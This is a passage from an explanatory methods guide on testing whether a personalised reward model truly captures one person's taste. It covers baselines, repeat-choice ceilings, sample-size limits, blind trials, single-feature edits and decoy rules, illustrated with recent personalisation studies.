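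The list of criteria has to come from the training data too. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. A language model wrote one answer with personal details about the participant and the other without. The researchers had a language model propose criteria to explain people's choices, then fitted a weight to each criterion. They repeated both steps for every split of the data, so neither the criteria nor the weights came from anyone in the test set.

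The rival models have to predict the same held-out choices. Swapping in another person's model is the most revealing comparison, and it gave Eldagla and colleagues their null result on two large datasets. The rivals should also include a crude rule. On answers written by Gemini, the fitted model in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* predicted 75.0% of choices correctly, but always picking the answer without personal details would have predicted 70.6%.

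### What a generic model can score on personal taste

*Personalized RewardBench* shows how well a model can do without information about the person. It contains 2,830 questions, each with a list of points that the person asking wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that covered these points and one that deliberately avoided them. The 70–75% accuracy reported earlier came from reward models that were not given the user's profile.

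The researchers attribute this to an overlap between personal wishes and general good sense. For example, one person wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor, which a sensible adviser might have offered anyway. The answers also differed in general quality. Human raters gave the intended answers between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, and the others between 4.30 and 4.55. The researchers treat the two sets as equally good, but a generic model could use the gap of about half a point to tell them apart.

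Style may also have helped the models pick the intended answer. A simple classifier that counted only function words, such as "the" and "of", picked it 61–65% of the time. The researchers conclude that style can't reliably separate the answers, but this accuracy is well above chance and close to some reward models' scores. When they paraphrased every answer, the accuracy of six reward models changed by at most 2.1 percentage points, so the models were not relying on exact wording. They could still have relied on length and structure, which can survive a paraphrase.

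A claim to have learned personal taste should therefore start from the best score that a model can reach without personal information. If that score is *g*, the highest possible score is *c* and the personal model scores *a*, it has captured this share of what was left to learn:

(*a* − *g*) / (*c* − *g*)

On this benchmark, a judge with each person's true criteria scored about 98%. If a generic model scored 75% and a personal model scored 80%, the personal model would have closed 5 of the 23 points between the generic model and that judge, or 22% of the gap. Reporting the personal model as 30 points above chance would make the result look much better, but the generic model is already 25 points above chance.

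### The ceiling on accuracy

Our designer's inconsistency limits how accurately even a perfect model can predict her choices, and we can estimate the limit by showing her some pairs twice. Suppose she picks her usual favourite in a pair with probability *p*, which is at least 0.5, and each choice is an independent draw. Her two answers match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². The best a model can do is predict her usual favourite every time, which is right with probability *p*.

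Let *d* be 2*p* − 1, which is 0 for a coin toss and 1 for a certain choice. The probability of a match is then (1 + *d*²)/2, and the best possible accuracy is (1 + *d*)/2. If she repeats a share *r* of her choices over many pairs, the average of *d*² is 2*r* − 1. Since *d* lies between 0 and 1, its average is at least the average of *d*² and at most the square root of that average. The ceiling on accuracy is therefore between

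*r* and (1 + √(2*r* − 1))/2

If she repeats 80% of her choices when shown the same pairs again, the ceiling on how accurately a model can predict her choices is between 80% and 88.7%. It is 80% if she is certain about 60% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest. It is 88.7% if she favors one option with the same probability on every pair. Asking her a third time wouldn't distinguish these cases, because in both she would give three matching answers 70% of the time.

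The calculation goes wrong if the draws aren't independent. If she remembers her first answers, she will repeat too many of them and the ceiling will look too high. If her taste changes between sessions, the ceiling will look too low. The estimate is also imprecise. If she repeats 48 of 60 choices, the 95% interval for her repeat rate runs from about 70% to 90%, so the ceiling could be anywhere from 70% to 95%.

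### How often people repeat their choices

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs of AI outputs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same output in 68.0% of cases, which would put the ceiling on a model's accuracy between 68% and 80%. They repeated 73.9% of the choices they had marked "much better" but only 58.6% of those marked "slightly better". Answering "about the same" the second time seems to have counted as a change, so participants might have repeated more of their choices if they had been forced to pick a side.

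The fitted model reached 72.8% on strong preferences, which may be close to the ceiling or more than ten points below it, because the ceiling could be anywhere from 73.9% to 84.6%. The researchers describe the model as approaching 73.9%, the repeat rate for strong preferences and the lower end of that range. The repeat rate comes from 46 choices and has a 95% interval of about 60% to 84%. Accuracy on everyday choices would probably be lower than 72.8%, since that figure covers only strong preferences.

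Other studies show how much the figure depends on the method:

- When Peng and colleagues showed participants their earlier choices on the most divisive pairs of screens and asked for reasons, 92.7% of the choices stayed the same. Seeing the earlier choice, and having to justify it, probably discouraged people from changing their minds, so this isn't a blind retest.
- *Beautiful secrets* (2022), a study of whether taste in images could replace a password, cites an experiment in which people rated 50 images twice. The median correlation between a person's two sets of ratings was 0.60, but individuals ranged from −0.09 to 0.90. People saw the images for only half a second in the first round, which may have lowered the agreement.
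- In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar two texts were, and every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. People may be steadier in judging similarity than in saying what they like, though agreement within one point is a lenient measure.

Because individuals differ this much, the builder should measure our designer's consistency instead of using a figure from other people. If there is no time for another session, the builder can look for circles, as *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) suggests. In a circle, someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random clicking produces a circle in a quarter of triples. The check needs no extra questions if the session already includes every pair from a few sets. A circle can also mean that she switched criteria between pairs, for instance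 from layout to colour.

A person can misread a question and still answer it consistently. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found a participant who had rated the same exchange of greetings with a chatbot 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Repeated ratings expose this kind of inconsistency, but they can miss a consistent misreading. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will do so every time. Similarly, if our designer takes "better" to mean "more impressive", she may repeat all her choices without judging which screen suits the app.

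Dropping the choices the designer doesn't repeat can change the result as well as reduce the noise. In ratings of harmful prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent people also judged the prompts less harmful, by 13 points out of 100. Excluding these people reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The builder should report results for all the designer's choices, even if the model was fitted only to the ones she repeated.

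### How little one person's test set can prove

The next table shows how precisely a test set measures an accuracy of 60%. The times assume 15 to 24 seconds per pair, because Peng and colleagues' participants spent 2.5 to 4 hours on 600 pairs.

| Held-out choices | 95% interval | Time to collect |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42–78% | 8–12 minutes |
| 120 | 51–69% | 30–48 minutes |
| 500 | 56–64% | 2–3 hours |
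| 2,000 | 58–62% | 8–13 hours |

An accuracy of 60% on one designer's 120 test choices in *DesignPref* is barely distinguishable from guessing, and its confidence interval easily includes the pooled scorer's average of 57.5%. Combining the results from all twenty designers gives a much more precise estimate, but only of whether the method works on average, not for that designer.

Even these intervals are too narrow if several pairs share the same screens. If a model overrates one of the four screens from a description, it can get three of the six pairs wrong. If this halves the information in the test, the 120 choices count as 60, and the interval widens to 48–72%.

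The usual solution is to resample whole requests. With 20 test requests, a program draws 20 at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the accuracy over all their pairs. It does this thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. *ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark for rebuilding scientific figures as editable slides, used this method to compare an automated judge with 2,990 human choices. The judge agreed with 72.4% of them, with an interval of 70.7% to 74.1%. That interval is hardly wider than the ordinary formula would give, but grouping could matter much more with 20 requests.

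When two models are tested on the same choices, only the pairs on which they disagree can show which predicts better. Suppose our designer's personal model and the pooled one disagree on 24 of 120 pairs, and the personal model is right on 15 of these. Its overall accuracy is five percentage points higher, but two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven 31% of the time. The personal model would have to be right on 18 of the 24, a ten-point lead, to lower that probability to about 2%.

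### A blind trial with the right judge

A model that predicts a person's choices well may still do badly when used to guide generation. *Personalized RewardBench* tested six reward models by having each pick the best of 16 answers. A language model given the users' criteria then graded the picks. The least accurate reward model, which was right on only 49–59% of the benchmark's pairs, came second of the six at picking answers. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and success at picking was 0.26. The paper reports that this was higher than for two older benchmarks, but with six models even a correlation of 0.8 could easily be luck.

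The builder therefore needs to test the steering itself. For each of 40 new requests, the generator makes 16 screens, and the personal and pooled models each pick one. The designer sees the two picks in random order, without knowing which model made each pick, and says which screen she would use and whether she would use it unchanged. If both models pick the same screen, the builder records a tie and moves on to another request. Because both picks come from the same 16 screens, only the models can explain a consistent preference for one model's picks.

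The personal model would need to win at least 27 of the 40 comparisons for luck to be an unlikely explanation. If she actually prefers its picks 60% of the time, it would take about 190 comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting that preference. She should be asked which screen she would use, not which better fits the app's identity, the question used in *GUIDE*.

She has to be the judge. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, used raters who were not the users, in a study with three stages:

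1. A language model read real chatbot conversations from a public collection and inferred lasting facts and preferences about each user. Three raters labelled these as plausible, uncertain or implausible.
2. Three raters decided which of these attributes should influence the answer to a new prompt. Each marked about 20% as relevant, whereas five language models marked 40–60%.
3. The five models each wrote answers with and without the attributes that most raters had marked as relevant. The raters saw the user's attributes and two answers in random order. For each attribute, they indicated on a five-point scale which answer they preferred.

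In 54.6% of the 1,101 judgements from the last stage, the human raters preferred the generic answer or rated the two as tied. The average rating was 3.18, slightly on the personalised side of the midpoint. When the same five models acted as judges, their averages ranged from 3.41 to 4.02. Several of the models also gave higher scores to answers that openly mentioned something about the user, which made almost no difference to the human raters.

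Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models on the human ratings, but the models' scores correlated with those ratings at only about 0.3. The raters' own scores correlated with each other at only 0.33 on average. At that level of agreement, one rater's scores would correlate at about 0.4 with the average of the other two, so the trained models did almost as well as another rater might have. The low agreement between raters may reflect how hard it is to judge on someone else's behalf, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the user should ideally be the judge.

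In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, the users did judge answers to their own questions, and the results were similar. When the instructions were to use personal details where relevant, participants preferred the personalised answer in 38.7% of cases and the generic one in 41.9%, and saw little difference in the rest. When the instructions encouraged using personal details wherever possible, participants preferred the personalised answer in 34.6% of cases and the generic one in 49.3%. When participants strongly preferred one answer, they chose the personalised one 45.0% of the time, but two automatic judges chose it 67.2% and 81.1% of the time.

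Both studies based personalisation on facts and preferences inferred from people's chats, not from their picks, so the results don't show that learning from picks fails. But a builder who relies on a model judge to evaluate personalisation is likely to overestimate how well it works.

### Changing one feature at a time

A model can pass all these tests for the wrong reasons. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a descriptive fit in which the three largest weights were for having more headings (0.65), being longer (0.57), and the relevance of the personal details (0.39). People may value structure and detail, or headings and length may just have occurred alongside whatever they liked.

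The builder can separate these explanations by changing only one feature at a time. Every light screen our designer had seen earlier was also sparse. Because generated screens are made of code, a program can make a dark version of each of 20 new screens while keeping the layout the same. If the model correctly predicts that she will pick the light version 80% of the time, there is only about a 0.3% chance that she picks it ten times or fewer, so 20 pairs are enough to expose a serious mistake. The builder can then compare sparse and crowded versions that share a background colour.

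This is harder with pictures and text, where changing one thing tends to change others. A generator asked for a darker poster may also move the headline. The builder should measure the other features after each change and discard pairs in which they changed. Changes that should make no difference, such as swapping one placeholder name for another, are also worth including. If they shift the model's score noticeably, the model has learned something irrelevant.

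A preference that holds for one screen may not hold for the next. *Personalized Emotional Intelligence in Generative AI through Symbolic Affective Reasoning* (2026) tests this by having people choose between two edits of a picture, then applying the same two edits to a similar picture. Thirty-five participants completed 6,214 trials. The builder could likewise apply one dark theme to both a teacher's profile and a course page. If the designer accepts it on only one, the model needs more than a single weight for darkness.

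The explanations that Peng and colleagues collected suggest that some preferences carry over from one request to another. The researchers repeatedly divided the requests into two halves and scored each participant's written reasons in both. Across participants, the two scores had a median correlation of 0.92 for readability versus visual polish and 0.84 for simplicity versus completeness. For light versus dark themes it was only 0.53, with about seven participants providing enough evidence. This shows that people keep giving similar reasons, but those reasons may not be what determined their choices.

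### Asking the person to endorse or correct the rules

Only the designer can say whether a model matches her standards, so the builder eventually has to ask her. The most direct way is to show her the inferred rules, but her agreement alone is weak evidence that they are right. Wu's participants defended choices they had never made, and many of the profiles that Ryan and colleagues generated would have suited almost anyone.

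Decoys make the test more informative. The builder mixes ten rules inferred from the designer's choices with ten inferred from another designer's, and asks her to accept, reject or correct each one. Designers share many tastes, so she will rightly accept some decoys, and the important result is how many more of her own rules she accepts. If she accepts nine of her own rules and four decoys, a gap at least this large in that direction would occur by chance about 3% of the time. If she accepts nine of her own and eight decoys, the rules may be true of her but are barely specific to her.

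The builder should also check whether fitting the model again produces the same rules. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) runs its prompt optimiser twice for the same person, with different random suggestions from the language model, and checks whether the same elements appear in both results. Fitting the model separately to two halves of the designer's choices would be a stricter check, and a rule that appears in only one of those fits isn't ready to show her.

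Zhang and colleagues give some evidence of how inferred rules go wrong. Of 1,225 attributes that raters rejected or doubted, 54% generalised too far, as when a model concluded from one translation request that a user was learning French. In another 16%, the model mistook details of the task for facts about the user, such as five years of marketing experience mentioned in a fictional cover letter. In a small test on 250 attributes, a checking program flagged weakly supported ones for revision, and the raters' acceptance rate rose from 58% to over 90%.

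The raters could judge only whether an attribute was plausible given the conversation, not whether it was true. A revision can also make a statement more acceptable by making it vaguer. Few designers would reject "sometimes prefers lighter screens", but a generator can't do much with it. Pairing a screen that follows a rule with one that doesn't helps by showing the designer what the rule does.

A person may accept a rule such as "avoid decorative photos" but keep picking screens that have them. The builder should then show her those picks beside the rule and ask which she stands by. She may decide that the rule applies only to pages where people are trying to finish a task. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that people's corrections could improve predictions of their later choices, so the builder can check whether the corrected rule predicts new picks better than the original. If it doesn't,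 she may still want the generator to follow it, because people can hold standards that their quick choices don't meet.

### Testing again after several weeks

A session on one afternoon can't show whether her standards last. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some of the same images again after six months. The weighted kappa between the two rounds was 0.54, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. Most changes were to a neighbouring score, and the researchers attribute the changes mainly to the annotator becoming more sensitive to errors in how the images represented the community. This is only one person, but if our designer became more critical in the same way, a model fitted to her early choices would gradually become too lenient.

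The builder could extend the monthly check on old screens by showing her 30 old pairs and 30 pairs from new requests, mixed together and without her earlier answers:

| She repeats her old choices | The model predicts her new choices | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| As often as before | As well as before | Her standards and the model still match |
| As often as before | Worse than before | The new requests or outputs differ from those the model learned from |
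| Less often than before | Worse than before | Her standards have changed |
| Less often than before | As well as before | Chance, or old pairs that no longer matter to her |

With thirty pairs of each kind, the builder can detect only a large change, such as a drop from 80% to 50%, and should combine results from several months before refitting for anything smaller. If her standards seem to have changed, asking her about the pairs she reversed will show whether she has become stricter, learned something about her users or grown tired of a style, which is the only one of these changes that might reverse by the next month.
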